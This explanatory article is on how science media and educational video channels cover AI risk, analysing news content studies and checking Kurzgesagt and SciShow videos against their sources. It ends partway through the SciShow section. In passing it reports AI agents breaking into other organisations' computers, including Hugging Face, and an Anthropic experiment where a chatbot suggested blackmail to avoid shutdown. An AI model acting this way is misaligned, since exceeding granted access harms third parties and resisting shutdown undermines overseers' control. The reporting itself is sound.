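# How science media and educational channels cover AI risk

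## What science media do and what counts as AI risk

Science media are the outlets and people who explain science to the general public, from newspaper science desks to video channels. Some of the largest are educational channels, which are video channels that present themselves as teaching, such as Kurzgesagt, SciShow and Veritasium on YouTube. Since 2023, science media have increasingly covered AI risk, which includes any harm artificial intelligence may cause, from present-day fraud to future human extinction. Reporters can find victims of fraud, but extinction is a prediction about machines that nobody has built yet, and prominent researchers disagree about whether it deserves serious attention.

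### Explaining, reporting and campaigning

Explaining means showing an audience how something works or why researchers believe it. SciShow, YouTube presenter Hank Green's science channel, exists to do this, and one of its episodes on AI drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Reporting means telling an audience what happened and who said what about it. For example, Goudarzi (2023) wrote a short news item on an open statement about extinction for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945. Her editor, John Mecklin, told Columbia Journalism Review that the item simply recorded the statement and mentioned that people differ about the dangers of AI. His interviewer had thought it sounded somewhat sceptical, so even a plain news item can leave readers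 with different impressions of the writer's view.

Campaigning means trying to change what the audience believes or does. AI safety groups are nonprofits that work to reduce severe AI risk through research, grants or campaigning. One British group, ControlAI, has worked with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

ControlAI also paid for the SciShow episode, so viewers can't reliably tell from a video's form who is backing it. This kind of payment is a sponsorship, which is money for a video or a segment of it in return for agreed content or a mention. A grant supports a maker's work more generally, with or without conditions on content. In both cases, a viewer would want to know who had editorial control, which is the power to decide what a piece says, including approval of its script or sources. Disclosure means telling the audience who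 paid and what the payer could influence.

### From present harms to extinction

The harms that people call AI risks differ mainly in their causes and in whether anyone could recover from them. Some are already happening. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted in 2023 that talk of monsters distracted from what AI companies were doing, and she listed data theft, energy use, biased systems and the pollution of the information supply. Many people would add job losses, which have begun but are still partly a prediction.

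Deliberate misuse is another AI risk. A September 2026 column in Business Day mentions requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said it had blocked these requests but could not tell whether they came from researchers or attackers. AI systems have also done damage that nobody requested. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that their agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks largely by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers.

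The two most severe AI risks, extinction risk and existential risk, are easy to confuse. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk includes extinction, but also the possibility that people survive and permanently lose control over the future.

Videos about AI risk can cover anything from workplace automation to catastrophe, and a count of "AI risk videos" would include both. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced video makers, required fellows to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society and counted both subjects towards the quota. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly makes TikTok videos about AI and work. Drew Spartz, who spoke to the fellows and runs the YouTube channel Species, makes narrative videos about how a superhuman AI might take over the world.

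The philosopher Seth Lazar, with Howard and Narayanan, raised a related complaint in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the phrase "risks from AI" is ambiguous yet suggests an autonomous rogue machine. They wrote that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever such a machine might do, and to do it much earlier.

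The term "AI risk" is so broad that it is easy to slide from one claim to another. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, that is good evidence that its developers did not fully control it. The break-in is relevant to extinction only if much more capable systems are coming, the same failures of control will persist in them, and people will be unable to stop what follows. A video that shows the break-in and then talks about extinction needs to include an argument for those assumptions, or viewers will make them without noticing.

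### The Statement on AI Risk

Much coverage of extinction risk goes back to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The Center is a San Francisco nonprofit whose mission includes research and advocacy.

Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, also signed. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time,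 had not signed, and neither had Meta's executives. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A common headline that week, "Experts warn", covered both groups, although the second includes the climate writer Bill McKibben and the law professor Laurence Tribe as well as Altman and Bill Gates.

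The sentence is deliberately short. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence text because more people could agree to it than to a letter. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a long menu of proposed remedies "dilutes the message". The preamble lists two aims, which are to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts and public figures take some of them seriously. A launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, put the first aim more frankly as a hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public and still seem respectable.

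Read literally, the statement committed signatories to placing work on reducing extinction risk from AI in the same class as work on pandemics and nuclear war, which assumes that some such risk exists. They did not have to hold any view on how probable extinction is, when or how it might happen, or what governments should do. They also did not have to believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, because one can give a smaller danger high priority if hardly anyone is working on it. The Center's own press release blurred this point. Its headline described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the sizes of the dangers rather than the priority they should receive.

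At least one signatory, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, did not believe that AI poses a risk of human extinction. He said so in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the statement's release, where he quoted New York Times and BBC headlines about AI possibly leading to extinction and wrote that the press coverage had surprised him. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, risks that deserve serious effort but not panic, and he thought that spending as much on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

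It is unknown how many others signed in that spirit. Lazar and colleagues guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance, and Schneier agreed. They inferred this indirectly, arguing that if the company heads believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they ought to be shutting down their data centres. That is a fair challenge to the company heads, but people do carry on with things they think are dangerous, especially when they expect a rival to carry on anyway. Hendrycks saw the signatures as a "coming-out" by people who had so far voiced their worries only in private. Both accounts could be true of different signatories. A video or article that cites the signatories, as SciShow's sponsored episode does, can use them only as evidence that several hundred people agreed on a priority.

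### p(doom)

The Statement contains no number. People then ask for one, informally called p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Users of the rationalist web forum LessWrong seem to have coined the term around 2009 as a half-joking shorthand, and it spread to the press in 2023 after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

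Two people who give the same figure may mean different things by it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task) arrives this century, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does. Leaving aside catastrophes without superintelligence,

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe given superintelligence) = 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10.

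The same person can honestly put the probability of AI doom at 40% or 10%, depending on whether the question assumes that superintelligence arrives. The figure also depends on what "doom" means. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, gave about a 50% chance that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction.

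Some hosts now ask the question regularly. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, a December 2026 episode of his programme Doom Debates, Liron Shapira put it to two Hollywood producers who had lost their jobs early in the AI boom. One of them said, "I think people will die, but I don't think it will wipe us out." Because the question does not define doom, it is unclear whether that outcome counts.

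A p(doom) therefore usually falls short of a forecast, which is a dated, defined claim about the future with a probability attached. It also differs from a scenario, which is a detailed story of one possible future. Even when a video presents that future vividly, it may not be the most likely one.

### Two views of what science communication is for

Scholars of science communication use the term "deficit model" for the view that the public lacks knowledge that specialists have and that communicators should supply it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, describes the problem in these terms when he tells The Philadelphia Inquirer of a "massive awareness gap with the public". So does Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. He decided that there was now plenty of research but too few people to explain it.

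On the other view, people must judge disputed matters for themselves, and a communicator helps by setting out the competing positions with their reasons and uncertainties. Green took this view of his own work, saying he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for the claim in its title. He described himself as an optimist by temperament who leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

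Filling gaps works well for settled knowledge, such as how a language model learns or the fact that Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement. Miotti has a point here, since people cannot judge a danger they have never heard of. But specialists have no agreed figure for the probability of extinction, and a communicator who fills that gap with one camp's estimate creates a false consensus by presenting a disputed view as one that experts share. The typical error of the second approach is false balance, which gives two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one.

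Identifying which error a piece makes requires knowing how expert opinion divides, and the loose summaries in circulation don't help much. The Philadelphia Inquirer says most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but cites no survey. The Center for AI Safety's press release credits a "historic coalition" with establishing extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. A list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined or was never asked, so it cannot show what share of the field agrees.

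### How the subject reached a mass audience

The first wave came in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It had over 1,000 signatories at launch and eventually more than 30,000. Hinton left Google in May so he could speak more freely, and the Statement followed at the end of that month. Popular Science was skeptical, running the headline "Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype".

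Then the talk died down, at least among people who write about technology policy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast note from March, treats the lull as common knowledge. That is an impression not based on any count of coverage, and the opposite had been happening on YouTube. In 2025 AI safety groups turned from persuading elite institutions to reaching the public through video makers. One paid collaboration by ControlAI that year drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel drew a total of about 8,000 across 2025 and 2026. Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

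The surge of September 2026 began with an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Later disclosures described some 1,200 agents that had sent one another over 70,000 messages. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini suggested that the break-in had given the public a concrete case of AI going wrong when people were already uneasy about jobs and data centres. This is a reporter's guess, though a plausible one. Business Day's columnist went further and wrote that the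 break-in caused the resignation. Coxon himself called such attacks "warning shots", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Coverage conveyed the headline better than the details. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," because current models are not clever enough. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He had been at the company for four months and left before any of his shares vested, which weakens the suspicion that he was trying to raise their value. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reported that he had worked there for three years, but his post, quoted in the same article, gives three years as his combined time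 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents or specific examples that the public or a regulator could act on.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added a percentage. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia disputed that figure. Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". President Trump called the concerns a "hoax", and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering. By then the media were also covering the coverage itself. WNYC Studios' public-radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to the debate, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. In December Shapira and his two guests were still discussing the Hugging Face break-in. They also discussed whether to have children and a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence.

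## What content analyses find in news coverage of AI risk

A content analysis samples published items and sorts what they say by fixed rules, which produces counts that most complaints about coverage of AI risk lack. Most content analyses on AI cover news text, and the largest include items published up to October 2024. Extinction is a minor subject in that coverage and appears far less often than jobs, deception and privacy.

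### How a content analysis works

Researchers start by choosing outlets, dates and search terms. These choices can decide the result, since a search for "superintelligence" will return more mentions of extinction than a search for "facial recognition". The researchers then define a list of categories, and coders (the people who do the sorting) assign each item to one or more of them.

If two coders read the same article and disagree about its category, the count depends on who did the reading. Researchers therefore have at least two people label some of the items separately, and they work out a score such as Krippendorff's alpha:

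alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the coders always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance. Coders can agree perfectly on a category that lumps unlike things together, so a high alpha doesn't show that the categories are good.

Reading tens of thousands of articles by hand takes too long, so recent studies use a language model to label them and check its labels against a sample labelled by human coders. The check measures precision and recall for each category. Precision is the share of the model's picks that the human coders also picked, and recall is the share of the human coders' picks that the model also picked.

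In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,060 statements, 38 of which human coders had labelled as existential risks. The model identified about 36 of the 38, a recall of 95%. It also put about 12 other statements in the category, for a precision of 75%, and so overcounted existential risks by about a quarter.

### British coverage in 2018

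*An Industry-Led Debate*, an early study by Brennen and Nielsen from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, on subjects including smartphones, running shoes and sex robots. Of all the articles, 12% mentioned Elon Musk.

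The Reuters Institute's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times the figure for government sources and nearly twice the figure for academics. The study's abstract counts sources rather than articles and says only that industry supplied more than any other group, so it is unclear exactly what the third refers to.

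Brennen thought this coverage amplified the companies' self-interested claims. The count is consistent with that reading but doesn't explain why journalists wrote what they did. They may have found the companies persuasive or been short of time. Brennen mentioned that news organisations had been cutting science and technology reporting.

These figures predate ChatGPT by four years, but the pattern seems to have lasted. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concluded from several studies that AI coverage was still led by industry and generally positive. If that is right, readers of ordinary AI news were more likely to see a story about a product launch than a warning.

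### Which harms the news reports

The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues comes closest to comparing coverage of extinction with coverage of present harms. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, from "ChatGPT" to "driverless car". After narrowing the results to national news outlets with a political rating, they tried to download 163,314 articles but got only 42,853 because of paywalls and missing pages. American outlets published 43% of the downloaded articles.

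GPT-4o then picked out 16,312 articles that described a harm from AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. Two authors sorted the summaries, starting with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies. The list had no category for existential risk, so they added one, defined as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation, along with 15 other categories. The two agreed very closely in their sorting (alpha = 0.97), but they kept revising the definitions as they went, and people outside the project might have agreed less.

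About half of the articles on harms (50.6%) mentioned societal risks such as job losses, deception and election interference. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Far fewer articles mentioned cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI (14.2%), unsafe content such as child abuse material (8.3%), existential risks (7.2%) or environmental damage (1.9%). The figures add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several harms. Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, over three times the share for existential risks.

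The 7.2% is easy to misquote. It is a share of the articles that report some harm. As a share of all the AI articles that the authors downloaded, it comes to about 2.8%, and existential risks make up 3.5% of the individual harm statements. The model's errors matter too. If it did as well on the full collection as in the test, one can correct its count by multiplying by precision and dividing by recall:

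7.2% × 0.75 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.7%

This is rough, because the error rates rest on 38 statements and apply to statements rather than whole articles.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the machine coding. The published instructions to GPT-4o define existential threats as unequal access to AI, which is the wording for the ethics category. This may be an error only in the appendix. If GPT-4o did receive that definition, it seems to have relied on the category's name instead, since it still found nearly all the statements that belonged in the category. Human coders also found 97 statements in the test sample that describe no harm, and GPT-4o recognised only about five of them, so the final count of harms probably includes some statements that describe none.

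The paper also drops six of its twelve broad categories because the model sorted them poorly. One of the six, system and operational risks, held 14% of all harm statements, twice as many as cognitive risks, so the published ranking omits a category that would be near the top.

The study has a larger gap on science media. To compare political leanings, it excluded outlets that its rating service classed as "pro-science". It also averaged its results over 34 months, so extinction could have dominated the news in the week of the Statement on AI Risk and still come out at 7% overall. The data end almost two years before the surge of September 2026.

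Existential risks had the largest share in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%) and the smallest in Africa, with 6.7% in North America. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more than left-leaning ones did (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less (0.7% against 2.4%). The share for existential risks was 23.1% among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample contained very few articles from them.

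### Differences between countries and political camps

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looks more closely at six countries. It is by the same three researchers as the 27-country study and uses the same database and the same 34 months, so the two papers can't independently confirm each other. It sorts 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o performed better with these categories, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled harms, against 0.60 in the 27-country study.

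The table gives the percentage of each country's harm articles that mention each kind of risk.

| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
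| AI system safety and failures | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Over-reliance and loss of autonomy | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant for every risk except privacy and security. But in some countries, most of the articles came from a single publication. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles and the Daily Maverick 72% of the South African ones. The paper suggests that South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic harm may reflect the importance of social justice there, but the figure may equally reflect the Daily Maverick's interests.

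The table has no row for extinction because the repository has no domain for it. Statements about extinction are counted under AI system safety, along with complaints that a system is unreliable or hard to explain, so the American figure of 20.1% is not the share of articles about extinction. In the paper's examples for this domain, left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbot guardrails that break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about catastrophe and loss of control over civilisation. This agrees with the 27-country result, but it is based on selected examples.

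Right-leaning American outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles about AI harms and discrimination or toxic content in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. The two groups often had opposite complaints about discrimination. Right-leaning outlets objected to chatbots skewed against conservatives and to a Google model that depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and about police wrongly arresting a pregnant woman after a facial-recognition match. All of these complaints are counted as discrimination whether or not they are true, so the figures don't measure accuracy.

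The choice of categories can seem to reverse a finding. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets had the highest figure in North America for coverage of "societal" risks, at 58.8%. In the six-country study, right-leaning American outlets had the lowest figure for "socioeconomic and environmental" risks, at 25.7%. This is probably because "societal" includes deception and political manipulation, which the MIT repository mostly puts under malicious use. Either figure alone could mislead a reader about how worried the right-wing press was about AI's effects on society.

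Evidence on whether British coverage varies with an outlet's political leaning is mixed. The 2018 study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics. Later work by Roe and Perkins, which Allaham and colleagues cite, found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI.

### Whom the articles quote

There is less evidence on sources. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) mentions an earlier study in which only 6% of the experts were women, and academics fared worse than experts from industry. It also notes that the vast majority of studies look only at American or British news.

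*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted 74 Swedish articles by who wrote them. Academics wrote 31, more than any other group. Politicians and people from nonprofits never wrote about long-term risk. A few academics stressed existential risk, but most did not, and the computer scientists tended to avoid long-term questions. These findings hardly fit the idea that campaign groups are pushing extinction into the press, but 74 articles from one country are weak evidence about the United States or Britain, where groups such as the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI work.

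CARMA, a media-monitoring firm, claims that Sam Altman and Elon Musk continued to dominate media attention to AI in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence about whom journalists quote, since an article can be about Musk without quoting him.

None of these studies compares how often company staff, academics and campaigners speak in articles about extinction, so they provide no count to support claims that AI safety groups or AI companies dominate that coverage.

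### Uneven by what standard

In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues call the coverage "skewed". They are surprised that cognitive risks and unsafe content get so little attention when both can severely harm individuals, and they find it perplexing that environmental harm is almost absent from the coverage, given the resources that AI consumes. These judgements depend on a view of how much coverage each harm deserves. Media critics also rely on such a view, usually without stating it.

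Suppose a country's press publishes 100 articles on AI harms and seven of them are about extinction, which is close to the real figure. The table uses invented assumptions to show how many would be about extinction if each harm got space in proportion to its weight.

| Standard | Assumption | Fair number of extinction articles | Verdict on seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | AI has harmed many people but caused no extinction | 0 | Too many |
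| Expert concern | 20% of experts name extinction as the most serious risk | 20 | Too few |
| Size of the possible loss | Extinction has a probability of 1 in 100,000 | 7 | About right |
| Size of the possible loss | Extinction has a probability of 1 in 1,000 | 89 | Far too few |

The last two rows show losses weighted by probability, assuming that other AI harms will do damage equal to one million deaths and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. If the probability of extinction is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from it is 80,000 lives, or about 7% of the total expected loss (80,000 ÷ 1,080,000). At 1 in 1,000, it is 8 million lives, or about 89% of the total (8 million ÷ 9 million).

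Whether harm has already occurred is the easiest standard for a reporter to apply, because victims and documents exist. But a reporter who applies it will not cover any danger without precedent, including one that a warning could help prevent.

Judging coverage by the size of the possible loss does account for such dangers, but the verdict then depends almost entirely on their probability, which people disagree about. Counting more articles won't settle the disagreement between people who see neglect because they think the probability is high and people who see hype because they think it is low. Few editors would accept the standard in the last row in any case, because extinction, unlike fraud or bias, produces no new cases to report, and after 88 articles on it, another would add little.

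Expert concern seems more workable, since journalists would not need a probability of their own, but they would still have to decide who counts as an expert and what to ask them. The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues comes closest to a test, because it compared news articles with the documents behind the MIT repository. Malicious use ranked second in the news and third in the documents, 71% of which mention it. Misinformation ranked about fifth in the news and last of the seven domains in the documents, with 46% mentioning it.

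The authors conclude that journalists emphasize tangible effects on society more than researchers do, but the differences in rank are too small to be strong evidence for this. The percentages aren't comparable either, because an academic list of risks is meant to be complete, while a news article usually covers one or two. An author may also list a risk without being very worried about it. Because the repository has no domain for extinction, the comparison can't show whether the news covers extinction more or less than researchers do.

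Extinction did not crowd out other harms in free English-language news outlets up to October 2024. Its highest share in any region was 9% of the articles on harms. A few extinction stories could still draw readers' attention away from present harms, but only an experiment could test that. Article counts can support the claim that the press neglects extinction only if they are combined with an argument about how likely extinction is.

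### Video

Video is little studied by comparison, although AI safety groups have been turning to video makers since 2025. One obstacle is that coding videos by hand takes a lot of work. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes studies of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, that hand-coded only 100 or 200 videos each, in one case out of 25,000 relevant ones.

A much larger study includes video but covers only the use of language models in health. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 21,773 items from news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, dated December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so over time. Most mentions of risk concerned inaccurate information, and few items explained that these models generate text instead of looking it up.

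In coverage of AI and health, TikTok videos and Reddit posts were less likely to mention risks than news articles and press releases were. It is unclear whether this holds for videos about superintelligence, such as Drew Spartz's AI takeover stories, which have little in common with clips about asking ChatGPT for medical advice.

Zhou and colleagues chose their questions with agenda-setting theory in mind. The theory holds that media have more influence over which topics people think about than over their opinions on those topics. The count describes what was available to viewers and doesn't test whether it changed anyone's mind. The same is true of the newspaper studies.

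Automation may allow researchers to analyse more videos. *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (October 2026) describes a method for collecting all the public videos from a list of TikTok accounts and using software to answer a fixed set of questions about each one. Researchers could adapt it to educational channels that cover AI, provided they checked the software's answers against those of human coders. Without such an analysis, judgements about these channels have to rest on individual videos.

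## Checking popular science videos on AI risk against their sources

Critics and reporters have singled out three videos on AI risk: an introduction to superintelligence by Kurzgesagt, the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, and a Species video about an experiment at Anthropic. Kurzgesagt and Species published lists of their sources, so anyone can check the narration against them. Most of the sources are relevant, but the narrators often claim more than the sources support. The critics make mistakes too, including one about who signed the Statement on AI Risk.

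### Kurzgesagt on superintelligence

Kurzgesagt's *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024) is a 17-minute animation about how software might come to exceed human intelligence. Brilliant, which sells online courses, sponsored the video, and the narrator advertises its course on language models at the end. The video's description also offers a "Survival Kit" from the channel's shop to anyone scared of an AI takeover.

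The narrator starts from the idea that intelligence is power. Humans, he says, run the planet because they learn and solve problems better than other animals. AI used to be narrow, meaning good at a single task such as chess. Machine learning, in which a program improves by training on data, then led to ChatGPT, which handles many language tasks but, he says, doesn't understand what it writes. Faster computers and more money will bring more powerful systems. One of these may be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn any mental task a person can.

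Because an AGI would be software, its owner could copy it a million times and put the copies to work on science, including AI research. Better AI would then build still better AI. This loop, called an intelligence explosion, might produce a superintelligence that makes people enormously wealthy or drives them extinct.

The narrator is most careful about the intelligence explosion, which has the least evidence behind it. He says that it might take months, years or decades, that "we simply don't know", and that all of this is speculative. Kurzgesagt's source page contains what looks like an earlier, more alarming draft of the script. The draft includes a line about some AI researchers fearing that the process "may be inevitable" and another about how scary it is that AGI could arrive suddenly. Neither line is in the finished video.

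The narrator still says the loop could be "incredibly fast", taking perhaps months or years. One of the sources for this passage, a 2018 paper by Gopal Sarma, distinguishes a hard takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, from a soft takeoff, lasting many months or years. By Sarma's definitions, the video's fast case is a soft takeoff. This matters because a soft takeoff may leave people time to step in if the first systems have design flaws.

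The narrator makes several other claims without such caution, including that most AI researchers expect human-level AI this century, "maybe already in a few years". The main evidence is a survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of 289 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. In a second survey, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the forecast was a 50% chance of automating 90% of human tasks within 25 years, counting from about 2019.

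A forecast that reaches 50% by 2060 must be higher by 2100, so "this century" is a fair summary if "expect" means "think more likely than not". The support for "a few years" is much weaker. The phrase seems to come from a 2023 economic model with an average arrival date of 2041 and an earliest possible date of 2028. The narrator attributes this one model's earliest date to most of the field.

Kurzgesagt's team also acknowledges on the source page that other researchers think AGI will take much longer or is impossible in principle, and cites a 2020 paper by the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland. The video leaves these views out, although its word "most" does allow for dissenters.

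The narrator also says that today's AIs do their tasks at least ten times faster than very skilled people. The source page lists three references for this passage, and none of them is about speed. The number matters because he goes on to imagine a million AGIs doing science around the clock at ten times human speed. If a human scientist works 40 hours a week, that is equivalent to

1,000,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42 million scientists,

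or nearly five times the 8.85 million researchers that UNESCO counted in 2018. Without the tenfold speed-up, the figure drops to 4.2 million, about half the existing workforce.

He adds that one could copy AGIs endlessly given enough storage. Two of the three references are about a more serious limit, the cost of running the copies. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT needed about 29,000 specialised chips and cost almost $700,000 a day in hardware.

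The most misleading line is probably that machine learning "allows algorithms to write their own code and improve themselves". Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, and people write the code that does the adjusting. The two companies that Kurzgesagt cites here, Amazon and MathWorks, describe software that learns from data, not software that writes its own code. The narrator warns viewers that he is "massively oversimplifying", but this simplification makes the self-improving AI at the end of the video sound as if it already existed in 2024.

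The narrator also says that "simply" building faster computers and spending more money will produce more powerful AI. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, whom the team cites, named better algorithms and data as drivers of progress alongside computing power. The team also cites the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge on the limits of ChatGPT. In the same article, Wooldridge doubts that language models alone will lead to what he calls "true AI". The narrator doesn't mention this doubt, though it concerns the next step of the video's argument.

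Three people gave feedback on the script: Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a research fellow at Harvard; Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time; and Robert Miles, a doctoral student who makes videos about AI safety. Kokotajlo and Miles both take extinction risk seriously. A sceptic such as Wooldridge might have caught some of these problems.

Kurzgesagt's funding disclosure is detailed but easy to miss. On the source page, the team says that the foundation Open Philanthropy sponsors the channel but had no influence on the video. The team also labels the cited organisations that Open Philanthropy funds. The video's description names only Brilliant as a sponsor.

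*Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI* is apparently by Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. He complains that Kurzgesagt, SciShow and the science presenter Kyle Hill present AI as an inevitable, god-like force destined to save or destroy humanity.

Kurzgesagt's narrator calls a superintelligence "a god in a box", so "god-like" is a fair description. But "destined" is unfair, because he says "may" and "could" throughout and admits that nobody knows how to build AGI. Brown's point about inevitability has better support. The narrator says at the start that "we're about to create" something that may end human dominance, and he closes by saying that we are running towards our future, whatever it is. He never mentions that governments could slow or forbid the work.

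The narrator promised more videos on possible AI futures. Brown's list of criticised videos includes two other titles, "Superintelligent A.I. Will Be Unstoppable" and "A.I. is about to change the world", without their channels, so it is unclear whether either is Kurzgesagt's sequel.

### SciShow's "We've Lost Control of AI"

Hank Green hosted the SciShow episode, released in late 2025. Brown responded with *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. The blogger at fromjason.xyz then joined in with the essay *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025).

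The blogger's most specific accusation is that Green reads out the Statement on AI Risk almost verbatim but omits the word "extinction". A partial transcription in the blogger's notes at fromjason.xyz supports this. In it, Green says the signatories warn that "addressing the risk of AI" should be a global priority. The statement's wording is "the risk of extinction from AI".

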